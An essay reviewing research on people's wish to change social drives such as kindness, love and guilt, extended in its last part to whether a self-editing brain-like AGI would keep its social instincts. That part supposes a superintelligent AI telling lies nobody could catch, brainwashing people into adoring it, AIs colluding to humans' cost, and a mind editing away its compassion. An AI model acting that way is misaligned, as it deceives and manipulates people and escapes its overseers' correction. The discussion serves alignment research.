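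The friends and relatives had similar priorities and wanted the participants to change less overall than the participants themselves wanted to. This is some evidence that the participants weren't just being selfish or blind to their faults. However, the participants had nominated these friends and relatives, and someone who treats his colleagues badly is unlikely to nominate those colleagues.

*Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reports how much people wanted to change each of 24 "character strengths", valued traits such as kindness, bravery and humour. The participants were 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online programme to increase their well-being, and 6,787 English-speaking adults who had completed a survey on a website. On average they wanted more of all 24 strengths, but their wish for more kindness, fairness,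 honesty and forgiveness was weaker than for most of the others.

The researchers then assigned 1,018 of the German speakers to eight weeks of training in one strength. Each person chose it from the five they most wanted to increase. An even split would have put about 4% of people in each strength. Self-regulation attracted 16%, zest 14% and hope 12%, while kindness attracted 1% and fairness less than 1%. The 1% underestimates how many people had some interest in becoming kinder, because someone who ranked kindness sixth could not choose it, but it is fair evidence that few considered it urgent.

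Ten percent chose training in love, which on this list means valuing close relationships in which people care for each other. That makes it nearer to attachment than to general goodwill. People evidently don't avoid changing their social drives altogether. They were about ten times as likely to choose training in love as in kindness, although both are directed at other people.

Gander and Wagner found that people's choice of which traits to change had more to do with happiness than with morality. People were less inclined to change traits closely tied to moral character, but this pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for several other attributes, including how strongly each trait was related to well-being. Among the English speakers, the best predictor of wanting more of a strength, apart from how much of it they already had, was how much they believed it contributed to well-being.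 The German speakers had a special reason to choose this way, because they had joined a programme that promised to make them happier, but the English speakers had joined no such programme and showed much the same pattern.

A few people want to be less kind, or at least less accommodating. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* describes an intervention in which participants chose a trait to change. Of the 874 who completed at least one weekly assessment, 257 wanted more emotional stability, 226 more conscientiousness and 196 more extraversion. The next largest groups were the 63 who wanted more openness and the 57 who wanted to be less agreeable, so fewer than 57 must have wanted to be more agreeable. Some of the 57 may have been people who could never say no, and for them becoming less agreeable might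 be a sensible and harmless goal.

### Wanting to be kinder but refusing the pill

Most people would like to be more agreeable, but only 9% would take a pill for kindness, partly because the questions ask for different levels of commitment. Ticking a box to say that one would like to be kinder takes no effort, and a person can mean it in the way that she would like to speak Portuguese. When she has to name her top three goals, spend eight weeks on one of them or take a drug, she has to weigh that wish against others that matter more to her.

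Research by Jonathan Berman and Sun, described by London Business School, found that people give improving their moral traits a low priority, partly because they believe they are already highly moral and partly because they expect other changes to make them happier. Asking for a drug to become kinder would also mean admitting a need for it, which is more embarrassing than asking for a better memory.

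This can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Goodwin found less desire for moral change even after controlling for how people rated their current traits. But the control may be incomplete. A woman who rates herself four out of five on both kindness and calmness may think four is enough for kindness and still want to be calmer.

People who lack a moral trait don't always want more of it. Sun and Goodwin found that people's goals for moral change were less closely related to their current traits than their other goals were. Gander and Wagner mention earlier research in which people who were more Machiavellian, or manipulative, had a stronger wish to become even more Machiavellian. This supports Persson and Savulescu's concern that those who most need moral enhancement will be the least likely to want it. In Gander and Wagner's own data, though, people who rated themselves as less kind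 did tend to want more kindness, so the concern may apply better to manipulative people than to those who are merely less kind.

Few people would put kindness at the top of a general list of traits to change, but they can also readily think of ways to become kinder when someone asks. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun and her co-authors asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. The most common answer was to become more compassionate, and people more often proposed doing more good than doing less harm.

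The pill itself also puts people off. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who was bullying another pupil and could join a four-week programme to increase empathy. Some participants read that the programme was a daily pill based on oxytocin, and others that it was a daily video game. The researchers described both as equally safe and effective. Support for the bully taking part was 42 points lower for the pill than for the game on a scale from 0 to 100, and participants' willingness to join themselves was 39 points lower.

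Participants disliked the pill more than the game, although both would have made people more empathic. This suggests that they weren't objecting mainly to changing a trait so close to a person's identity. They may have felt that a change they achieved by playing a game would still be their own, or they may have distrusted drugs. The reasons they gave suggest a good deal of distrust. A third of the objections were that drugs shouldn't be used for this purpose, and others were that the programme was superficial or wouldn't work. Some people worried that the pill was unsafe, although the researchers had told them it was as safe as the game. None of the five most common objections was about the bully's identity, though people may care less about preserving a bully's character than their own.

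Participants were also about 13 points more willing to require a pill for someone else's child than for their own. This gap is smaller than the one between the pill and the game, but it matters for compulsory moral enhancement because parents who vote for such a programme may expect it to apply to other families.

### Love that comes from a pill

Nyholm guessed that people would be disappointed to learn that a partner's love depended on a drug. Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova (2024) ran apparently the first experiments on public attitudes to love drugs. Participants read about someone who no longer loved a partner as much and restored the feeling with either a drug or psychological therapy. They judged the drug less morally acceptable than the therapy, partly because they thought the resulting love was less authentic, less intense and less likely to last.

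One version of the story described a revolutionary pill, "proven 100% reliable", that intensified romantic love. After a month of treatment, the character came out of the bathroom one morning and suddenly felt madly in love. In *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy*, Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues (2024) objected that this was nothing like the drugs Earp and Savulescu had in mind. Those drugs would support couples therapy, as some people hope MDMA could, and the couple would still have to make most of the effort themselves.

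Buyukbabani and colleagues gave 288 people in the UK one of three stories about Paul and Sophie, who have been together for ten years:

- **The reliable pill.** Paul, with Sophie's consent, takes a pill that is 100% reliable, and his love gradually returns over a month. This repeated the wording of Lantian's second, less magical experiment.
- **The nudge.** The story is the same, but the pill is only fairly reliable, and its effect depends partly on Paul's mindset and motivation.
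- **Assisted therapy.** Paul and Sophie are married with two young children, and a retreat, talk therapy and romantic holidays have all failed. They join a university study and take a pill in two therapy sessions. For a few hours it helps them to feel connected and talk openly, and afterwards they have to apply what they learned.

People considered the assisted therapy much more morally acceptable than the reliable pill, and were more willing to try it themselves and to allow it. They also thought the love it produced was more authentic and would last longer, but not that it was more intense.

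It is hard to know which part of the story made the difference. Readers may have sympathised with a couple who had small children and had tried everything else, preferred a treatment that both partners took, or been persuaded by a longer text. Buyukbabani and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results and want future studies to separate these elements. Two of them, Earp and Savulescu, were also testing a defence of their own proposal, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

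The comparison between the reliable pill and the nudge is cleaner, because the two stories differ by only a few sentences. People who read about the nudge approved of the treatment more, were more willing to allow it, and rated the love as more authentic. They didn't find the story significantly more realistic, so the researchers concluded that people preferred the nudge because it left room for Paul's own will. That seems plausible, and it would help explain why people preferred the video game to the empathy pill. But with fewer than 100 people reading each story, the study could have missed a modest difference in realism, and some readers may have distrusted anything said to work every time.

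All of these stories are about strengthening love, so they don't show how people would judge a drug that ended it.

### Imaginary pills and healthy volunteers

People's stated wishes to change a trait have some bearing on whether they do. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which people who said they wanted more of a Big Five trait tended to increase in it, in both their self-ratings and their daily behaviour. They may have exaggerated their progress, since people who want to change presumably like to think they have. People also often predict their own behaviour badly, and an imaginary pill is especially hard to judge because nobody has seen its effects on someone they know.

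People who want to look good may say they want to become more agreeable, but they may also deny needing a drug to make them kinder. The figures from rating scales are therefore probably too high, while the 9% in the drug survey may be too low. Anonymous questionnaires reduce this bias but don't remove it, because people also like to think well of themselves.

Most of the participants came from a few rich countries. The drug studies used Americans and Britons, and more than half of Gander and Wagner's English-speaking sample came from the United States, though it included some people from the Philippines and elsewhere. People from communities that prize obedience or piety might rank the traits quite differently. Yeshiva students, for example, might put sexual desire near the top of the list of things to change, and the percentages wouldn't show how much of that wish came from their rabbis'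 influence.

The samples also leave out many of the people with the strongest reasons to want a drug. Riis and colleagues studied healthy young people, and Gander and Wagner's German-speaking sample excluded anyone who was depressed or in psychological treatment. Such studies would include few men like those in the sertraline trial and few women in Bonnie's position, so the 9% is a poor guide to what people would choose if a social drive were ruining their lives.

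## What do the reasons for changing a social drive have in common?

People who want to change a social drive usually judge it by something else they care about, such as their safety, their children or a promise. That is nearly trivial, because they need some standard to judge it by. Their choice of standard is more informative, as is whether they want to remove the drive or only adjust it.

### Seven kinds of reason

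The reasons fall into seven rough kinds. The table gives a case of each, and most of the cases come from Earp and colleagues.

| Drive | Change wanted | Reason | Value behind the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's attachment to Rob | Weaker | It harms her | Her own safety |
| A man's sexual attraction to children | Weaker | It may harm others | Care for children |
| A husband's craving for internet sex | Weaker | It clashes with a commitment | Loyalty to his wife |
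| A follower's love for a cult leader | Weaker, or directed at someone else | It has the wrong object | Her family's concern for her |
| A prisoner's sexual arousal | Weaker, but not gone | It is too strong | Control over his own life |
| A woman's love for an abusive ex-boyfriend | Weaker | It hurts | Hope of loving someone else |
| A yeshiva student's attraction to men | Gone | Other people disapprove | Faith and belonging |

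The husband was a Christian who felt that what he called his sex addiction was ruining his marriage, and his doctors prescribed naltrexone. The prisoner was one of the ten men taking anti-androgens at an English prison. Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues (2024) interviewed all ten about their treatment in *One a Day Keeps the Prison Away*. He masturbated ten to fifteen times a day and wanted to cut this to three or four, but another man complained that three to five times a day had taken over his life. So there is no fixed level at which a drive is "too strong". The same kind of reason applies to drives that are too weak, as when a couple want to revive a fading attachment.

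The pain a love causes doesn't always match the harm it does. A follower who loves a cult leader may be very happy while she gives away her savings, while a man whose love is not returned may be miserable for a few months and then recover. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which 93% of people said that someone they passionately loved had rejected them, and 95% said they had rejected someone who felt that way about them. If pain were enough to justify an anti-love drug, nearly everyone would qualify for one at some point.

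Saying that a drive has the wrong object usually needs a further reason. Attraction to a child is wrong because acting on it would harm the child, and a married man's crush on a colleague is wrong because of his promise to his wife. But having the wrong object is still worth treating as a separate kind of reason, because it calls for a different remedy. The follower doesn't necessarily love too strongly, and nobody would object if she loved a kind husband just as much. Existing drugs mostly change how strong a drive is, so they are poorly suited to changing its object.

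Disapproval can also produce several of the other reasons, because a love that a community punishes becomes painful and dangerous.

### Losing one attachment

Most people who want an anti-love drug seem to want to lose one attachment and keep their capacity to love. The woman who couldn't get over her abusive ex-boyfriend was scared that she would "never be able to be in love again", and wanted to stop loving him partly so that she could love somebody else. Long notes that Ovid's methods for ending a love included finding a different sexual partner, which wouldn't help someone who wanted to give up love altogether. Earp and colleagues criticize existing drugs for lowering desire in general, when someone might want to lose only their desire for a person they can't have.

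Nobody has surveyed people who want an anti-love drug, though, so "most" is a guess based on a few testimonies and many imagined cases. A drug that affects love for only one person is also easier to defend, which gives philosophers a reason to imagine that kind.

People who choose castration are a possible counterexample. *Choosing Castration* (Wibowo, Wong et al., 2022) analysed survey answers from 208 members of an online community who had chosen castration, most by surgery or other physical means and some by drugs. Asked about the advantages of having no genitals, 25% of those who answered mentioned becoming non-sexual, and 28% mentioned psychological benefits such as a "eunuch calm". Some evidently wanted to stop desiring anyone at all.

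But giving up lust is different from giving up attachment. Of the 208, 62.5% were in a relationship, and nearly half were married or in a civil union. Many of these relationships may have begun before the castration, which took place at an average age of 47, and lasted through it. Only about a fifth of the 208 said they had no interest in sex with other people, though 80 of the 208 took androgens after castration, which can restore some desire. Many also had reasons for castration unrelated to desire. In *Sexual activities, erectile dysfunction, and the use of sexual management strategies*, a later survey, 19 of 94 people said they had chosen castration to lower their sexual desire, while 36 cited distress about their gender or body and 24 cited medical reasons.

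Ascetics are a clearer counterexample. A monk or nun who takes a vow of celibacy gives up romantic love for everyone, however suitable the partner. Wibowo and colleagues list religious celibacy among the motives for castration found in earlier research. Earp and colleagues regard a general loss of desire as a fault, but an ascetic who wanted help keeping such a vow would take the drug for that effect. Many ascetics would say they are making room for the love of God or for compassion toward everyone, so they would want to keep some social drives and perhaps strengthen them. Others want to be free of attachment to anybody. The generalisation therefore fits the heartbroken fairly well, but not everyone who might want to love less.

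### What people hold against a drive

In several rows of the table, the value that counts against a social drive is another social value, such as care for children or loyalty to a spouse. The table can't show whether this is usual, because ethicists picked most of the cases to make a point.

The reasons given in the prison interviews are more mixed. One man mainly wanted to sleep. He complained that his arousal woke him at night and that, however tired he was, he couldn't get back to sleep without masturbating. Another had asked for medicine because he was embarrassed by his erections on the way to and from work. His reason was partly social, since embarrassment depends on what other people think.

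Even when people describe how they would like to be more moral, many say they would do it for themselves. Jessie Sun reports in *Motivations for taking the moral high ground* (Washington University in St. Louis) that nearly half of the people in her study were motivated mainly by benefits to themselves. Another 16% thought mainly of their immediate family, and fewer put friends, acquaintances or people in general first. The more someone expected to benefit from a moral change, the more motivated they were to make it.

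"For my own sake" may include self-respect, so these people weren't necessarily being selfish. But self-respect is different from care for children or loyalty, and many of them also expected to be happier. The generalisation is probably true of drives that threaten other people, such as a violent temper, but not of the full range of changes people want.

### Asking for more

Requests to strengthen a drive usually seem to come from people who already have some of it. A couple who want to revive their love remember what it was like and still care enough to try. Persson and Savulescu's "motivational bootstrapping" likewise requires a little concern to begin with. Sun says that people who don't consider themselves especially compassionate tend not to feel much need to change.

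Gander and Wagner found evidence that appears to contradict this. For nearly all of the 24 character strengths they studied, people who had less of a strength wanted to increase it more. The average correlation was −0.26 among their German speakers and −0.14 among their English speakers, where 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse one. When a friend or relative rated the German speakers' strengths, the correlation was −0.15. These correlations are weak, and the English speakers showed no meaningful relationship for fairness or forgiveness.

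The two findings are compatible, because someone can have a fair amount of a trait and still want more of it. A reasonably kind woman may wish she were as patient with her mother as her sister is. The generalisation matters mainly for people with almost none of a drive, and the evidence supports it somewhat better for them. Gander and Wagner cite research in which people high in psychopathy or narcissism were no keener than others to change those traits. *Pandora's Box* describes a four-month study of 467 people who in general did not want to change how manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic they were. Some did, however, and their wish predicted real change.

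A person might also ask for a drive he has never felt, for reasons that have little to do with the people it would be directed at. A man who has never been attracted to anyone might want a love drug because his parents keep asking for grandchildren. A prisoner with no compassion might want some if he thought it would impress a parole board. But people probably need some concern for others to want more compassion for those people's sake.

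### Doctors who feel less

Most of the drives discussed so far were causing trouble, but clinicians often dampen their empathy, which people generally admire. *Walking a fine line* warns that a doctor who becomes too empathetic may suffer compassion fatigue, stress and anxiety, and may give ineffective care. Ineffective care endangers patients, while the other effects mainly endanger the doctor, so the reasons for feeling less empathy are partly social and partly self-protective.

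Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of doctors and comparable non-doctors while they watched videos of a needle pricking someone's hand or foot, or a cotton bud touching it. In the non-doctors, seeing the needle activated brain regions involved in feeling pain. According to *Empathy in Clinical Practice*, the doctors showed a different pattern, with activity in regions involved in self-control and attention. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* describes a follow-up that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The non-doctors had both an early and a late response to the painful scenes, and the doctors had neither. The dampening therefore seems to begin almost immediately, which makes it unlikely that doctors decide to suppress their feelings each time they pick up a needle.

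Clinicians' reduced response to pain may also be limited to the kind they see at work. *Length of Acupuncture Training and Structural Plastic Brain Changes in Professional Acupuncturists* found that acupuncturists rated painful scenes as less unpleasant than a comparison group did, although the groups did not differ in their general tendency to empathise or to catch other people's emotions. If the reduction is limited in this way, clinicians learn to respond less to needles but still respond normally to a friend's bad news.

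These comparisons can't show that medical work caused the difference, since people who find needles unbearable may choose another career. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* found that more senior medical students rated other people's pain lower than beginners did, but about the same as people with no medical education did. The beginners' ratings were unusually high, so some of the apparent hardening may be new students calming down. Brain scans did show a difference between the senior students and the untrained people. In the senior students, activity in regions linked to empathy rose less steeply with the pain they perceived.

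Feeling less also has a drawback. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* suggests it may both help and harm, and cites studies in which medical practitioners were less accurate at recognising expressions of pain. A doctor who overlooks pain will probably undertreat it, which would defeat the purpose if she had dampened her empathy to care for patients better. Bloom's advice to keep compassion and do without empathy is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because a compassionate doctor still has to notice who is suffering.

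Clinicians are a partial counterexample to the idea that people weaken only the drives that are ruining their lives. The counterexample is partial because these experiments measured what doctors feel but not what they want to feel, and some may regret the change.

### Easing a guilty conscience

Guilt is a social drive too, because it can move a person to confess, apologise or make amends to someone he has hurt. When the President's Council on Bioethics warned about memory-blunting drugs in 2003, one of its worries was that people would use them to get rid of guilt.

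The Council was thinking of propranolol and stronger drugs that might follow. In one experiment, volunteers who had taken a drug of this type found an upsetting story very sad when they heard it, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than other volunteers remembered a dull version. In a pilot study, emergency patients began taking propranolol within six hours of a traumatic event, usually a car accident, and continued for ten days. Three months later, they had weaker physical reactions to reminders of the event than patients who had taken a placebo, although the two groups had similar symptoms of post-traumatic stress by then.

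A driver who caused such an accident by drinking could take the same tablets as the woman he injured, and both could truthfully say they took them because the memory hurts. The Council imagined a criminal who dulls his memory of one offence before committing the next, and people who ask for the drug in advance so that they will feel less shame about something they intend to do. It also suggested that an attacker might want his victim to take the drug so that she would feel less wronged. It admitted that some of these scenarios might be far-fetched.

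Lawler (2004) thinks drugs for controlling mood are a more fundamental problem, because people need not fear their memories if they can stop those memories from making them feel bad. He describes the underlying wish as one "to feel good without having to be good".

The example is a good one even though nobody has shown that many guilty people want propranolol. The drunk driver wants to ease his guilt for his own comfort, while concern for his victim is a reason to keep it. This reverses the pattern in which a social value is the reason for changing another social drive.

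It also shows that pain alone is an incomplete reason for changing a drive. We also need to know whether the pain is a fitting response and whether it does any good. A careful driver who could not have avoided hitting a child may feel guilty for years, and easing that guilt would wrong nobody. Rob's case is less clear. He wept after beating Bonnie, and if his remorse was sincere, it presumably hurt. A drug that eased it would have removed one of his few motives to stop, though it had not been enough to stop him.

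### Stated and actual reasons

The reasons people give for wanting to change a social drive are an unreliable guide to why they want the change. A man who wanted to stop feeling guilty about an assault would probably not tell a doctor that. He might say instead that he had flashbacks and couldn't sleep, which could also be true. The reasons ethicists discuss are even less reliable because the ethicists select them.

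Earp and colleagues say they start from a "best case" for an anti-love drug. Douglas gives his hypothetical Smith the best possible motive, such as a belief that he ought to improve, a desire to act morally or a concern for the public good. A real person might be trying to save his job or avoid a divorce. Sympathetic cases help show that a drug could sometimes be justified, but they don't show how people would use it. Specker and colleagues found six kinds of argument in the debate over moral bioenhancement, and none is about the reasons that actual patients have given.

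Ethicists rarely write about the less admirable requests to change a social drive. A son might want to stop feeling bad about not visiting his mother. A manager about to dismiss a hundred people might want a week without sympathy. A man having an affair might want to stop loving his wife to make leaving her easier, and he could describe this to a doctor as recovering from an unhappy marriage.

The reasons people give for a choice may not be their real ones. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* discusses the common tendency to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. Long takes a related example from the philosopher Jon Elster about covenant marriage, which is harder to enter and to dissolve than ordinary marriage. A couple may say they chose it because they believe in lifelong commitment, but one of them may have agreed only because refusing would have looked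 like doubt.

The men in the prison interviews had an especially strong reason to give acceptable answers. Voluntary medication to lower sexual arousal is now available in 12 prisons in England and Wales, as *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences* reports, and some prisoners must show that they have become less dangerous before they can get parole. All ten men told Lievesley and colleagues that they wanted to change for their own reasons, but the researchers also found outside pressure, which they called "forced compliance". The researchers had assured the men that the interviews would not affect their parole, but some may not have believed this. Some answers do sound candid. One man said he hoped to go on masturbating three or four times a day, which he probably would not have said to please a parole board.

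People don't always give the most flattering reason, either. Nearly half of Sun's participants said they wanted to be more moral mainly for themselves, when they could easily have mentioned their children. But PsyPost points out that the study asked what changes people felt motivated to make, not what changes they were already trying to make. People who act on that motivation may have different motives.

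A change can be good even if the motive for it is unflattering. A prisoner who takes anti-androgens only to get parole may still be less dangerous while he takes them. His motive matters mostly for predicting what he will do later, because he has little reason to continue once he is free. Anti-androgens can cause breast growth, weaker bones and liver damage, so few people would take them for long without a strong reason. Researchers could learn a good deal about these men's reasons by finding out which of them still take the tablets after supervision ends.

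## Would a mind that can edit itself keep its social instincts?

A prisoner who wants less sexual desire has to ask a doctor for tablets, keep taking them and put up with the side effects. A self-editing mind could directly turn down that desire, or its compassion, attachments or wish for approval. Nobody knows which of these it would keep, because no such mind exists.

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out a proposal for something close to a mind that can edit itself. He wants to know how programmers could give a future AI good motives, and he suggests starting from human social instincts.

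### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects a future kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and form motives by methods like those of the human brain. He calls it brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2* he describes it as a machine that could invent language, science and technology from scratch, as people did, using the same algorithmic tricks. It wouldn't be a simulation of anyone's brain, and it wouldn't necessarily have human drives.

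*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sets out the underlying theory of the brain. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns from experience. The "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows rules that our genes specify. It supplies rewards and penalties, such as a reward for eating when hungry, which shape the desires that form in the learning subsystem. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write those rules as code called the reward function.

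A brain-like AGI would have no kindness unless something in its reward function produced it. Today's language models pick up a good deal of ordinary human decency because they learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, but a brain-like AGI wouldn't learn that way. Byrnes imagines a person with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. This person learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it if he likes ice cream. But he feels no wish to fit in, and if Ahmed looks sad, this person notices without being moved.

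### The drives Byrnes would build in

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces much of human social life to a single "compassion / spite circuit", which he divides into four kinds of reward:

| | What the other person feels in general | What the other person feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| **A friend** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
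| **An enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy Reward resembles empathy, but over time it produces compassion for one's friends. Approval Reward makes people want to be liked and to get credit for helping. It works even when they are alone, because they imagine what their friends and heroes would think of them. Byrnes believes this is where pride comes from, and why most people follow rules when no one is looking.

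He thinks an AI would need both of the friendly rewards. Sympathy Reward alone would make it want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and a powerful AI might then strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward would counter this by making the AI want to respect people's preferences.

Byrnes would leave out the two hostile rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests that an easy way to do this is to lock the setting that marks people as friends or enemies on "friend". He isn't worried that such an AI would be too gentle with bullies, because it could fight them out of sympathy for their victims, using a sensible plan. This partly answers people who defend anger as a moral emotion. Anger often makes people act before they have a plan, and a mind that thought fast enough might not need to act without one.

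But on his theory, the circuit works by briefly simulating what another person feels, so a mind without spite might not be able to simulate a spiteful person properly. He therefore allows that an AI might need a very small amount of spite, or might need it only during training.

Byrnes also sees basically no use for lust, play, loneliness or love in this work. An AI built to his plan might therefore never have the kind of attachment that kept Bonnie with Rob. Like Smith, he judges these drives by his own values, but he is choosing for another mind.

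### Power and drift

Byrnes is far from confident that the plan would work. Parts of his 2026 notes are a debate between an imagined optimist and pessimist, and one topic is power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist points out that a superintelligent AI could invent lies that nobody could catch, so it wouldn't picture getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains to make them capable of adoring it more.

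The optimist answers that pride doesn't always depend on an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and hardly anyone tries to manipulate a cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive even when one side has all the power, but that they won't do so automatically.

Byrnes also worries about what he calls the "value drift dilemma". If programmers lock in some of an AI's values, such as the badness of torture, they prevent it from growing morally, and it may break when the world changes. If they lock in nothing, they can't tell what it will want later. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards the second, because human societies already live that way. He hopes the AI would use its foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it. In a footnote, he says he thinks his plans would be stable under self-modification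 "if they work at all", but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

### Why a caring mind might stay that way

A mind can only decide whether to delete a drive based on the motives it has at the time. If it wants something, it generally has a reason to keep wanting it, because wanting it makes the mind more likely to get it. A mother offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her children would refuse, even if she knew she would be content afterwards, because she would be thinking about what would happen to them. A self-editing mind with compassion could refuse to delete its compassion for the same reason.

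Byrnes made a similar point in an online exchange with Wei Dai, who also writes about AI and ethics. Byrnes accepts that agents can cooperate without friendship or compassion, by working out what each stands to gain. But a future without friendship, compassion or connection seems bad to him, and he finds it hard to believe that more reflection would change his mind. A mind with similar drives would presumably see it much the same way.

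Dai is less sure where reflection leads. He thinks people and AIs might both conclude that they should care only about themselves and cooperate with anyone strong enough to be worth it. Powerful AIs would then look after each other, and humans would lose out. He also finds it plausible that people will eventually want to stimulate their own pleasure directly, or to live in a virtual world with artificial friends. He doesn't want this now because he might discover better values and would get a better deal by waiting, but he expects both reasons to stop applying.

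Byrnes replied to the first suggestion that selfishness makes no sense until an agent wants something for its own sake, and that one of the things it wants can be other people's welfare. This is a good reply, because reflection can't produce selfishness from nothing. It works less well against the artificial friends, since someone who spent all day with them might feel as much friendship as ever without that instinct benefiting any real person. Byrnes himself raises the further question of whom an AI would feel friendly toward, and mentions AIs, humans, animals and teddy bears. An AI could keep all its compassion but direct it toward other AIs.

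The example of the mother with the pill may also mislead us about human-like minds in general. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that our second-order desires come mostly from Approval Reward. We generally want to have whatever desires would impress our friends and heroes if they could read our minds. If they would admire us for changing, we want to change, so wanting approval gives us no particular reason to keep the desires we have. Byrnes expects an AI without Approval Reward to guard its goals closely. An AI with Approval Reward would let its goals change as people do, and reflection might change the AI even more than it changes people, because the AI would have more ways to alter itself.

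If he is right, the drive for approval, which is supposed to make the AI respect people, would also make it relaxed about becoming someone else. Compassion would be safer from editing, because an AI that wanted other people to be happy would have a plain reason to keep wanting it. Approval would help to protect compassion as long as the AI admired compassionate people. If it came to admire ruthless people, approval would weigh against compassion, much as a yeshiva student's respect for his rabbis may weigh against his own desires.

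### How a mind might lose its compassion

Compassion takes time and resources away from other goals, and it hurts. Byrnes thinks that people are constantly deciding, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that they tend to do whichever feels better. A man who can't bear to look at a beggar can give him money or cross the street. A mind that can edit itself could instead make sure that the sight of a beggar never distressed it again.

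Whether a mind that can edit itself would keep its social instincts depends on what it wants. If it wants a beggar to be better off, deleting its compassion won't help, because the beggar will still be hungry. If it only wants to stop feeling bad about him, deleting its compassion will work. Most people probably have both motives. A drunk driver who takes propranolol for his guilt is acting on the second, and a mind that could edit itself without a prescription would be tempted to do the same every day.

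A mind that reflected on its compassion might also reject it for respectable reasons. According to Byrnes, people's social instincts begin with crude cues such as faces, the way someone walks, and the sound of human speech. A mind that examined itself would notice the bias that Bloom criticizes in empathy. Persson and Savulescu advise correcting this bias through imagination, but the mind could instead decide that a biased instinct is a poor tool and replace it with a rule that counts everyone's welfare equally.

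Deleting a feeling because it conflicts with a moral rule might be moral progress, but the rule could be wrong in some way the mind hadn't noticed. People who follow a principle to a horrible conclusion often stop because the conclusion horrifies them. A mind that had already deleted that feeling would have one fewer way to discover its mistake.

### An invented vote

The order in which a mind makes its edits could matter as much as its reasons for them. In an invented example, a mind has four drives: compassion, attachment, approval and ambition. Each proposed edit gets a score from each drive, based on how much the edit would help or hurt that drive's aim. If the scores add up to more than zero, the edit passes.

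Suppose the mind considers deleting its compassion. Compassion contributes −7 to the decision. Attachment contributes −4, because the mind would treat its loved ones worse, and approval contributes −5, because others would think less of it. Ambition contributes +8, because compassion often hinders it. The total is −8, so the mind rejects the edit.

Now suppose that it considers three deletions one after another and looks only at the immediate effects of each:

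| Proposed edit | Compassion | Attachment | Approval | Ambition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, delete attachment | 0 | −5 | 0 | +6 | +1 |
| Then delete approval | 0 | already gone | −5 | +6 | +1 |
| Then delete compassion | −7 | already gone | already gone | +8 | +1 |

Every edit passes, and the mind ends up with only ambition. The mind never changed its view of compassion, but lost compassion after removing the two drives that would have helped to preserve it.

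Foresight prevents this sequence of deletions. If the mind can see that deleting attachment will lead to the loss of compassion, compassion contributes −7 to the total for the first deletion instead of 0. The total falls from +1 to −6, so the mind doesn't delete attachment.

Foresight saves compassion in this mind even if we also count ambition's future gains. Over the whole sequence of deletions, ambition gains 6 + 6 + 8, or 20 points. Compassion loses 7, attachment loses 9 and approval loses 10, assuming that attachment and approval lose nothing from each other's deletion. The total is −6, so the package fails. Foresight wouldn't save compassion in every mind. If ambition had gained 27 points over the sequence, the package would have passed at +1, even with every drive's future gains and losses counted.

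Foresight can also fail because nobody planned the sequence of edits. Suppose the mind suspends attachment and approval for an afternoon to get some work done. During that time, a proposal to delete compassion would pass by one point. Once attachment and approval returned, both would favor restoring compassion. If each drive's score for restoring it is the opposite of its score for deleting it, the vote would be 4 + 5 − 8, or +1, and compassion would come back if the mind had kept a copy. Without a copy, the afternoon's suspension would have led to a permanent loss.

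An obvious safeguard is to require every edit to win a vote of the original four drives, including any that the mind has since deleted. This precommitment would stop the slide at the third step, but it would also protect bad drives, which is a small example of the value drift dilemma. If one of the original drives had been racial aversion, it would keep voting against its own removal even after the mind had deleted it, and might help to bring itself back.

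Nobody knows whether a real mind would add up its motives in anything like this way, and I chose the numbers to make the point. A mind in which compassion had a veto would never get past the third row. But the example requires only that a mind uses its current motives to judge edits to those motives and sometimes fails to think three steps ahead.

### From drug users to self-editing minds

People who want to change a social drive tend to judge it by something else they care about. They also tend to want to lose one attachment rather than all of them, and to strengthen drives they already have. But they make these choices with bad tools, in front of other people, over months or years. It isn't clear how much of this pattern would carry over to a mind without those limits.

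The most obvious difference is precision, because existing drugs act on far more than their target, whereas a self-editing mind could change a single number in its reward function. But Bonnie may have needed a different kind of precision. In Byrnes's theory, the innate rules are general, and the part of the brain that learns holds everything a person knows about a particular man. By the same logic, a brain-like AGI might find it easy to delete attachment altogether and very hard to find and delete its attachment to one person. Most heartbroken people seem to want to lose only that one attachment, but an AI in a hurry might delete them all because it knew how to make that edit.

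Changing the reward function also wouldn't immediately change what the mind had learned to want. A man who stops enjoying cigarettes may still reach for one after dinner. The mind could keep behaving kindly for a while out of habit, which would make the edit look safer than it was.

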